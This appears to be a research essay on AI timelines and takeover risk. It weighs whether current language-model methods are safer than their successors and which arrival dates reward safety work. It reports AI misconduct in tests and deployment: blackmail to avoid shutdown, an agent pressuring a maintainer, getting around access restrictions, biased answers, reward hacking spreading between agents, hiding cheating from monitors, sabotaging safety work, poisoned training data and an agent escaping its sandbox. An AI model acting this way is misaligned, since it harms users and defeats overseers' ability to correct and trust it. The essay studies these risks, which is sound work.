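Hadshar and Lintz were right that the field might become more crowded and less Western. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public models from closed developers on 3 December. The gap varies by ability, and in October Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

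A three-month lead gives a company little time to carry out the plan Alexander considered in 2023, in which a careful company that is two years ahead saves its lead to use just before AI becomes dangerous. Alexander already doubted that anyone could keep such a lead, because competitors had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months. The leading companies' unreleased models are stronger than their public ones, so their actual lead is longer than three months. But if their security is as weak as Paul Christiano believes, a company that stopped could lose that lead quickly.

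However, developers have become more willing to talk about limits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also admitted it did not yet know how to reach fully self-improving, aligned AI safely. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment.

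On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

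OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and equals e raised to the power of the log loss. Hoffmann's formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.937, or a perplexity of about 6.9, as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time. Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures a week earlier, although they help show competitors the company's progress.

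Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable and companies could easily game it. Such a limit would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the measure ignores.

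OpenAI's figures support Kaplan's criticism. Mowshowitz notes that they show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, the agreement would hardly have restricted OpenAI until late 2025, although reasoning models transformed what its systems could do in that time. Some of the flat stretch in the curve may be an artefact, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the measurement.

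In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. He compared downloadable reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, and found that newer ones still scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result applies to the leading companies, which he considers far from certain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller because companies would work harder on everything the limit did not cover.

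Even halving the speed would be valuable, because it would turn a one-year takeoff into a two-year one. The extra year would be twice the time gained by early arrival in the example above, and nobody would have to hurry towards AGI to get it.

Companies face more competitors than in 2023, but their leaders are more willing to accept limits, apparently because their own systems have alarmed them. According to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. If alarm is what makes agreement possible, the date superintelligence arrives matters less than how long people spend with alarming but controllable systems. In 2023, Alexander imagined a frightening accident that persuaded everyone to cooperate, and pointed out that it would help much more five years before dangerous superintelligence than five months before.

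An agreement among American companies would still leave out Moonshot and its Chinese competitors. This part of Altman's argument has held up best. Forethought thinks China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead if AI research were not fully automated until 2045, so a later agreement would depend more on the two governments than on a few companies in California.

### How much safety work AI could do during takeoff

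Cotton-Barratt and Ord were writing about safety work done by people during takeoff, but much of the hope now is that AI systems will do this work. Hadshar and Lintz suggest that it is much easier to build an AI that helps with alignment research than to solve alignment, and much easier to evaluate such research than to do it. They add that language models may be unusually easy to align. If they are right, a few months of takeoff could produce more safety research than decades of human work.

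In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported encouraging results from using AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods reduced these faults more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did.

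"Well-characterized" is an important qualification because it means someone had already identified each fault and found a way to measure it. The agents could therefore try a method, check the score and try again. AI has advanced fastest on tasks of this kind, and thousands of copies could do such work during takeoff. But the fault that matters most for takeover is a capable system hiding its aims, which nobody can reliably measure. Agents that lowered measured deception might only have taught a more capable model to deceive in ways the test missed.

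Someone also has to decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match or beat the best model's score about 4% of the time. Testing more than one model makes a lucky high score more likely, so the 60% is weak evidence that any of them could judge the proposals at all.

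Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two of them scored close to chance and one scored below it. In the months between the two tests, AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. So far, skill at solving well-defined problems evidently hasn't brought skill at choosing research directions.

People scored 77%, disagreeing with the experts' labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so evaluating safety research seems hard for them too. This casts doubt on Hadshar and Lintz's claim that evaluating the research is much easier than doing it, at least for proposals that nobody has tried yet. Evaluating finished work may be easier, particularly if it comes with measurements.

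For now, then, AI systems could do much of the measurable work during takeoff while people chose the directions and judged the results. Suppose AI does 90% of the work of safety research a hundred times as fast as people, and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. A project that used to take 100 days takes 10 days of human work and 0.9 days of AI work, so research goes about nine times as fast. A month of takeoff would produce as much research as about nine months without AI, enough to justify the trade in the example above even if hurrying had only a 50% chance of lengthening takeoff. If people have to do 30% of the work, research goes only 3.3 times as fast, and the trade is not justified even if hurrying is certain to add six months.

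The same AI systems would also speed up capabilities research. That work needs human judgement too, but more of it can be scored automatically, so AI may speed it up more than it speeds up safety research.

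## Whether current methods are safer than what might replace them

An early superintelligence might also be less dangerous for a reason that does not depend on takeoff speed. Developers would probably build it with current methods, which Forethought suggests "might be unusually safe". Forethought considers this the most convincing reason to think takeover is less likely on short timelines, but still thinks the overall risk is quite likely lower on longer ones.

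If current methods are safer than their likely successors, people can't judge whether a later arrival of superintelligence would reduce takeover risk without a view on whether scaling current methods would produce it. Extra years would give safety researchers more time, but other researchers could use those years to invent less safe methods.

### What models learn from human text

In the 2010s, many researchers expected AGI to come from agents that learned by trial and error in games and simulated worlds. In a 2022 essay archived by Longterm Wiki, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI and now leads it at Anthropic, argued that language models give developers an easier starting point. An agent trained from scratch on games would have learned to survive or to win, but would have known almost nothing about what people value. Its developers would have had to teach it how human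 society works and write an objective that matched human wishes. A language model already knows a great deal about human preferences when pretraining ends, and it is not yet pursuing goals of its own.

Forethought draws the same contrast with systems trained to win the strategy game StarCraft. A language model learns what "harmless" means long before it can run a company or attack a computer network, so developers can work on its behaviour while its mistakes still do little harm. It can also fill in what an instruction leaves out. A robot rewarded only for tidiness might throw away a running experiment, but a language model controlling the robot would infer that nobody wanted that.

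In 2020, John Wentworth estimated in *Alignment By Default* that deep learning had about a 10% chance of producing aligned AI if it continued on its course. Some researchers are now far more confident. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that developers are already getting models to do what they intend, and compares the models to the world's smartest 12-year-old. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

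### Readable reasoning and visible data centres

A reasoning model's chain of thought is another protection, because a person or another model can read it and may notice that an agent is planning to cheat. Nobody can read the internal numbers of a game-playing program in this way.

How much this helps depends on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a 2024 essay, argued that alignment would be much easier for a system that has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems than for one that can solve them without writing anything down. The commenter accepted that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

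Hardware also provides some protection, because training a frontier model takes data centres that only a few companies can afford and that governments can find. The expense makes surprises less likely too. Garriga-Alonso, quoted by Transformer, thinks no new model will give its owner a decisive advantage, because models cost so much and improve so smoothly. Developers can therefore fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure.

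However, this protection is much weaker against copying than against training. Someone who steals a trained model's weights can run it on far fewer machines than its developer needed to train it. The hardware argument also depends on failures staying small enough to learn from, which is less certain once AI systems do most of the research on their successors.

### Why Byrnes expects a successor to lack these protections

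Steven Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from a brain-like learning algorithm instead of language models, accepts that today's models mostly seem nice. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he calls it implausible that their niceness is merely a front for scheming. He attributes it to pretraining, which makes a model imitate the people in its training text. People who write something kind are usually not preparing to betray the reader, so such a model usually isn't either.

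He estimates that 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitation. In a made-up example, an untrained network has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of producing a difficult proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, and later training raises it to 30%. The first increase takes about 156 doublings and the second about eight, so pretraining accounts for about 95% of the doublings. That supports his view of where the model's abilities come from. It is weaker evidence about the model's aims, because eight doublings could be enough to change which of its many learned behaviours the model usually shows.

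Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would get its aims from its reward function, the code that scores what it does, and none from imitation. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing gets people ice cream, but it would not want to queue unless it already wanted ice cream. Similarly, it would learn that people hate being deceived, and could use that fact to please them or to deceive them more carefully.

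Most people care about others partly because evolution gave them innate social drives. Byrnes believes a programmer could write the equivalent for an AI in perhaps a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines should be, and finding out is one aim of his research. The obvious substitute, penalising the system whenever its overseers see it behave badly, rewards avoiding detection as much as behaving well.

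A brain-like system would also keep learning after its release, so the results of a safety test would apply only to the system as it was that day. This would weaken the plan of using less capable, trusted models to watch stronger ones. Suppose a strong system has spent six months building a new company. Byrnes argues that a weaker overseer can't judge one of its decisions in isolation, because the decision depends on everything the stronger system has learned about that business. The overseer would have to learn it all too, and its own aims might change as it did so.

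Byrnes puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 90%, according to *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety disagree with him and see language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. He is still less pessimistic than some, because programmers can choose an AI's reward function directly, whereas evolution could shape human desires only by selecting genes.

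The argument is most convincing for a system that never imitates people. Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company, is trying to build something close to that. But other proposed successors are quite different. If Gary Marcus's combination of neural networks and explicit rules worked, part of it might be easier to inspect than any current model. The danger from new methods therefore varies widely, and Byrnes describes one end of the range.

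Ryan Greenblatt expects developers to combine a new method with language models, in which case some protections might survive. In a reply to Byrnes, he wrote that developers could carry over training on human feedback, as well as methods for examining a network's internal workings and containing untrusted systems. Whether niceness would also carry over depends on which part of the combined system sets the goals. A language model that only advised a reward-seeking planner would give the planner knowledge of people without making it care about them.

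Byrnes doesn't recommend staying with language models, because he thinks they can't become AGI, and that if they could, they would soon invent the more dangerous kind of system themselves. He also expects that developers could get language models to AGI only by removing what makes them safe, since they would have to rely more on reinforcement learning and let the models keep learning after release. This last objection matters even to people who reject his ideas about the brain.

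### Knowing what people value without acting on it

A model pretrained on human text can imitate either a nurse or a con artist, and the con artist needs to understand people at least as well as the nurse does. Owain Evans, who studies how misbehaviour arises in language models, told 80,000 Hours that researchers have found something like a knob inside models that makes them more or less evil. Leike (2026) concedes in *Alignment is not solved* that it would be pretty easy to make a malicious but equally capable version of Anthropic's Claude.

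Defenders of current methods can answer that pretraining gives models motives as well as knowledge. Dario Amodei writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from it, as Transformer reports. But these presumably include ambition and resentment, and people with ordinary human motives have seized power many times.

Present models sometimes act against rules and values that they can explain well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. There have been real cases too. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer to pressure him into accepting its contribution to a software library, which he had rejected.

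Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports milder behaviour by Claude. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and it got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified.

Other failures are harder to notice. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of the interview with Evans describes a test in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. Probably no one intended this bias, and a user who saw only one answer could not have detected it.

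None of these systems tried to take control of anything, but the cases are evidence against the idea that a model that understands human values will reliably follow them. Leike, Forethought and Byrnes all expect a system without that understanding to behave worse, and these cases don't settle whether they are right.

### What heavier reinforcement learning does

Pretraining can protect us only as long as later training doesn't undo its effects. In her 2022 *Appendices* to a longer argument about takeover, Ajeya Cotra wrote that she would expect "an AI takeover eventually" if developers trained ever more powerful agents by reinforcement learning on varied tasks, with human feedback and automatic rewards. She would expect this even if developers tested for bad behaviour and trained it away. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that reinforcement learning is a concern because it "is about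 solving problems, not mimicking humans".

Byrnes divides the training that follows pretraining into two stages. In the first, people reward pleasant answers. A model that is reliably nice and one that is nice only until it gets an opportunity to misbehave give the same answers, so this stage leaves the balance between them where pretraining set it. In the second, developers reward success at checkable tasks, which favours whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating that the check doesn't catch. Byrnes sees this as trading trustworthiness for competence. Better checks would reduce the loss of trustworthiness for a given gain in competence, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

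In an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, a model that learned to cheat while training in real coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of these things. Evans says that when the researchers used the model on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

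The history of released models is more encouraging. Leike says that among the first models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests. These warning signs made him nervous enough to write an internal memo in 2025. But over the following months, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became better behaved while their developers continued to increase reinforcement learning. Blackmail and similar behaviour in Anthropic's tests fell to almost zero after the company added a modest amount of training material aimed at it.

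Leike bases this mainly on automated audits. One AI agent puts the model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, and a separate model judges the result. As Christiano warned, models may behave well because they recognise such tests. But when Anthropic removed a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model became both less aware of them and less misaligned. If its good behaviour had been an act, we would expect it to have become more misaligned.

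More reinforcement learning doesn't always make models worse, at least while people can understand what the models are doing. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not yet superhuman and researchers can still read their outputs to find out what went wrong. He too hopes AI researchers will find a solution for superintelligence.

Evan Hubinger, who runs stress tests of alignment at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he worries less about pretraining than about reinforcement learning that rewards the outcome of long tasks. An agent rewarded for a company's profits after a year might learn that money, influence and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Developers would then be unintentionally teaching it to seek power. As models take on longer tasks, companies have more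 reason to train them this way.

Anthropic concludes in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It acknowledges that it could be wrong if models recognise tests more often than it believes, or if their tendencies change suddenly as they get larger. Either problem would matter most for a superintelligence.

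### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most safety tests examine one model at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on what happens when agents can see one another's work. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used about 20,000 agents running on six commercial models, though most ran on a single OpenAI model.

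Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the supplied tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed. Under the instructions, agents could not write code just to satisfy the tests and had to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly. When agents of the main model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check had labelled each submission in the record accepted or rejected. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

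An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that the record made cheating seem permitted and showed agents a method that worked.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the record was labelled accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings.

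Byrnes credits the models' niceness to their tendency to imitate, but that tendency may have made them behave worse here. A model that imitates the text in front of it will behave better or worse depending on how others in that text behave. If a superintelligence consists of millions of cooperating copies, tests of a single copy could badly underestimate the danger.

This evidence is limited because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated. Not every model built with current methods has this weakness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model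 did, so which models cheat more may depend on the situation.

### Reasoning and training data that hide a problem

Agents in Vaid's experiments often wrote in their reasoning that they were copying a cheat because the record had accepted it. An overseer could have read this and intervened, but agents may not always reveal their cheating in this way. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers used a model's written reasoning to detect cheating, then penalised the model for the cheating they detected. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A later study found that models can learn to hide their reasoning even when developers penalise only their final actions.

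Making models more efficient could also make their reasoning less readable. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, far less than the thousands of numbers the model computes internally to choose it. A model that passed those numbers directly to its next step might reason better with the same amount of computation, but nobody could read its reasoning. Developers could make this change and still call the result a language model, so the current paradigm could survive but lose readable reasoning, one of its main safety advantages.

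Human text is also a less dependable foundation than it looks. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a stress test of Anthropic's defences. The researchers asked Claude to produce training data that would pass a screen similar to the company's own and still make a small research model misaligned. After enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the screen, and Anthropic has other defences.

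*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) separately found that filters can miss data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave, though the misbehaviour was broad enough for standard tests to detect after training. Together, the two papers suggest that developers can't tell what a model will learn just by checking that its training data looks decent.

### How the choice of method can reverse the comparison

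A calculation with invented numbers shows what follows if current methods are safer. The earlier example of inferring the method from the date gave an 86% chance that an early superintelligence came from current methods and a 31% chance that a late one did. Suppose that with current methods the risk of takeover is 20% if superintelligence arrives early and 10% if it arrives late. With new methods, suppose it is 50% early and 40% late. The total risks are then

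early: 0.86 × 20% + 0.14 × 50% ≈ 24%

late: 0.31 × 10% + 0.69 × 40% ≈ 31%

Late arrival is more dangerous overall here, even though it is ten percentage points safer under each method, because more of the late arrivals involve the dangerous methods. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Similarly, a hospital that takes the sickest patients can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if it treats every kind of patient better.

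A forecaster who learned that superintelligence would arrive late should therefore become more worried. But it does not follow that a government would make people safer by hurrying. Suppose superintelligence is on course to arrive early, and a government delays it without affecting how developers build it. The chance that they use current methods stays at 86%, and the risk becomes

0.86 × 10% + 0.14 × 40% ≈ 14%

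The delay has lowered the risk from 24% to 14%. The 31% applies to futures in which superintelligence is late mostly because current methods weren't good enough, and the government's delay doesn't make those methods any worse.

The result changes if the delay leads developers to switch methods. If all of them used the extra years to adopt a new method, the risk would be 40%, and the delay would have done great harm. In this example, the delay still lowers the risk as long as a project that would have used current methods has less than about a 39% chance of switching.

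| Situation | Chance that developers use current methods | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 86% | 24% |
| Late arrival, with no deliberate delay | 31% | 31% |
| Deliberate delay, methods unchanged | 86% | 14% |
| Deliberate delay, every project switches to a new method | 0% | 40% |

If the methods are equally dangerous, the reversal disappears. When both carry a 20% risk early and a 10% risk late, the total risks are also 20% and 10%, whatever the date implies about the method. Late arrival looks worse in this example only if new methods are at least 18 percentage points more dangerous than current ones. Nobody has measured this difference, and the objections to current methods suggest it may be smaller than it seems.

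The reversal also disappears if AI researchers could quickly find whatever current methods lack. In that version of the earlier example, the chance that superintelligence came from current methods was about 67% if it arrived early and 36% if it arrived late. With the original risks, the total risk would be about 30% for early arrival and 29% for late.

The way a government delays AI could affect how likely developers are to switch methods. If it limits only chips, developers have a stronger reason to look for methods that need fewer of them, and those are the methods Byrnes fears most. A delay that also slows research into new training methods, as Plan A would try to do, is more likely to keep developers on methods that safety researchers have studied. But it would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can monitor research.

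## Which timelines most reward work against takeover

Researchers and donors who want to prevent a takeover have to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. The value of preparing for a date depends on how likely that date is and how much the work would lower the risk, not just on how high the risk is. Suppose the risk of takeover is 90% if superintelligence arrives early and 20% if it arrives late, and that a year of someone's work would lower the early risk by 0.1 percentage points or the late risk by 1 point. If both dates are equally likely, preparing for the late one lowers the overall risk ten times as much.

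### Forethought's formula

In January 2026 Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, writing for Forethought, argued that even the reduction in risk is only part of the answer. They express the benefit of an effort on a given timeline as

benefit = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding takeover, and K is the value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript 0 marks values without the extra effort, and 1 marks values with it. K runs from 0, the value of a future after a takeover, to 1, the value of the best future people could achieve. The second term covers work that improves a future without takeover, for example by preventing a human coup. For work that only prevents takeover, K₁ equals K₀, so the second term is zero and the benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by K₀. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth twice as much on a timeline where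 the future would be twice as good.

MacAskill and Taylor apply this to three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have achieved it, and software improvements will drive a fast takeoff. Governments and most industries will have adopted little AI, and safety organisations will have more money than they can usefully spend in the time left.

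By the end of 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies, perhaps after a slump in AI investment, and China may be ahead. But people will have had ten years to get used to AI at least as good as today's. By the end of 2045, safety researchers will have had almost twenty years to work out a strategy, and they may be able to use human-level AI workers during a slower takeoff. But the researchers may have few good opportunities left if the field has become crowded or the important decisions are made in China.

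### The value of the future, row by row

To estimate K for each date, MacAskill and Taylor assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a near-best future. Each of them then guessed four probabilities, each conditional on people having avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above it.

| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
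|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
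| Product of the four rows | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead over all other countries at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, and the chance that the United States does at 85%, 55% and 35%. She thinks a decisive Chinese lead would end in extreme concentration about half the time. For an American lead, she uses her coup estimates of 22%, 10% and 7%. On these estimates, the risk for 2027 is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, and nearly four fifths of it comes from an American coup. The same calculation for 2045 gives about 27%, with over nine tenths of it from a Chinese lead.

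The other catastrophes are mainly engineered pandemics and wars between great powers. A longer wait for superintelligence means more years in which one could happen, but also more time to build defences and negotiate treaties, so this row changes little.

The third row covers whether enough of the people in power have values that careful reflection would turn into the right ones. MacAskill's figures are less than a third of Taylor's because he gives some weight to the idea that only people who already sympathise with utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, would qualify. Many readers will reject this idea. Including it greatly lowers his totals, but it affects the comparison between dates much less because it lowers all three.

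In the last row, people with good values still fail to reach a near-best future. They might commit permanently to values they haven't thought through, fall for persuasive but false ideologies, or fail to reach agreements with people who want something else. Taylor worries more about such ideologies on long timelines. MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of this row.

Taylor and MacAskill both rate the future most highly if AI research is automated in 2035. Taylor's total for 2035 is 1.29 times her total for 2027 (0.27 divided by 0.21), and MacAskill's is 1.54 times his. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 should therefore prepare for 2027 rather than 2035 only if they could lower the risk in 2027 by at least 1.29 points, on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 points, on MacAskill's.

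Taylor's published total for 2045 is 0.14, which appears to be a mistake, because her four rows multiply to 0.157. With the published total, work aimed at 2045 would have to reduce risk by 93% more than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. With the corrected total, it would have to reduce risk by 75% more. The correction doesn't change the order of her three dates or the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

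### China's influence on later futures

MacAskill and Taylor had expected the future to look better on longer timelines, and they say China's influence was the main consideration they had underrated. They expect China to gain influence over time because it may learn to make advanced chips and because a later takeoff would depend more on expanding industrial production, which China may do faster.

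American export controls could strengthen this trend. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord notes that by 2035 the controls would have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry. The United States is still tightening them. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to four Southeast Asian countries in late November 2026, after new restrictions meant to keep China from using data centres abroad. Such measures probably help America keep its lead if superintelligence comes soon, but could help China overtake it later.

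The estimates also depend on how much worse a Chinese lead would be than a US lead. If we give China the same risk of extreme concentration as the United States in each year and keep Taylor's other rows unchanged, her totals become about 0.22 for 2027, 0.31 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2045. The total for 2035 is still the highest, but 2045 is now nearly level with 2027. Her third row also reflects worries about China, so removing them completely would raise the 2045 total further.

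Forethought has little confidence in any of these numbers. Taylor calls most of hers "illegible guesses", and Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. It considers the formula more important than the figures. This is reasonable, since nobody has a good way to check a guess about how wise the people in power in 2045 will be.

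### Neglect and predictability

The other half of the formula, the reduction in risk, is where short timelines have their main advantage. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by an early date, so each person's contribution is a larger share of the total. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a model. He assumed that nobody knows how hard AI safety is, and that each doubling of the work therefore adds about the same chance of success. An extra year of work is then worth ten times less if ten times as much work will be done in total. The value of work for an early arrival, compared with a late one, is

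ratio = (relative probability) × (relative foresight) × (late work ÷ early work)

Foresight helps people choose useful projects, because they can choose more easily if they know roughly what AI will look like. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates and took the medians. They thought AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the 50 years after that. They also thought present work was 1.5 times as well targeted at an early arrival as at a late one, and expected ten times as much total work before a late arrival as before an early one. Multiplying these three ratios gives 3.3, so early arrivals deserved more attention even though they seemed much less likely.

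Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done now attracts more people, whose work attracts still more. This model favoured late arrival by about 1.5 to 1. The probabilities of early and late arrival have changed a great deal since 2015. If we treat the two periods as equally likely and keep his other medians, both models favour the early period, by factors of 15 and 3. But his early period runs until 2035, so we can't use these results to choose between preparing for 2027 and preparing for 2035.

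Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives another argument for preparing for short timelines: someone who prepares for 2027 and turns out to be wrong still has time to make a new plan, whereas someone who prepares for 2045 may have no time left if superintelligence arrives sooner. He makes an exception for work such as building a community, which people can't rush at the end.

### Work that takes years to pay off

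Long timelines favour projects whose benefits compound. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. He estimated that an hour spent early on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. Specific research done decades ahead, by contrast, might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because researchers could easily choose the wrong problem. He therefore recommended a decade of training, fundraising and recruitment, with more of the direct research to follow. That decade is now over, so following his advice today would mean putting more people into direct research.

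Delaney notes that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later in their careers. Campaigners may also achieve more under a later American administration if the present one is unusually unlikely to regulate AI.

Delaney finds the arguments for focusing on short timelines a bit stronger overall. He suggests that people concentrate on the date by which they think AI has only a 30% chance of arriving.

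### How the answer depends on overall risk

Delaney gives one more argument for focusing on early arrival and one more for focusing on late arrival. If takeover is unlikely overall, most takeovers probably happen when superintelligence arrives unusually early, so people who want to prevent takeover should prepare for early arrival. But if takeover is very likely, most futures in which people survive probably involve late arrival, so people should work on making those futures succeed. He calls this "playing to your outs", after the cards that could still save a losing hand.

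Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and that early arrival is 18 percentage points more dangerous whether the overall risk is low or high. Out of 100 futures, we get:

| Overall risk | Early risk | Late risk | Takeovers, early and late | Survivals, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (11%) | 20% | 2% | 10 and 1 | 40 and 49 |
| High (89%) | 98% | 80% | 49 and 40 | 1 and 10 |

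When the overall risk is low, superintelligence arrives early in ten of the eleven cases that end in takeover. When the risk is high, humanity avoids takeover in eleven cases, and superintelligence arrives late in ten of them.

Estimating how much extra effort would help takes more than counting futures. A common assumption is that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, in which small improvements matter most when success and failure are about equally likely. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Success without dignity* that we are in this middle region and not "stuck at the bottom". On such a curve, a small improvement raises the chance of success in proportion to P × (1 − P), where P is the current chance of success. With low overall risk, this is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if AI comes early and about 0.02 if it comes late, so the same improvement does eight times as much good if AI comes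 early. With high overall risk, the two figures swap, and the improvement does eight times as much good if AI comes late.

If the risk is 50% for an early arrival, as in Paul Christiano's estimate, and 20% for a late one, the figures are 0.25 and 0.16. Work would then reduce risk by 56% more on the early timeline, just above MacAskill's threshold of 54%. Neglect would increase the early timeline's advantage, but someone with only a year to work might not achieve as large an improvement.

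### Researchers, funders and students

Forethought advises experienced researchers and policymakers to prepare for short timelines if they can start immediately. They need no training, and skilled people will be scarcer than money if there is little time to recruit. Delaney gives the same advice to people who work at AI companies or hold key government posts, but thinks high-school students should focus on longer timelines, even if both groups agree on how likely each timeline is.

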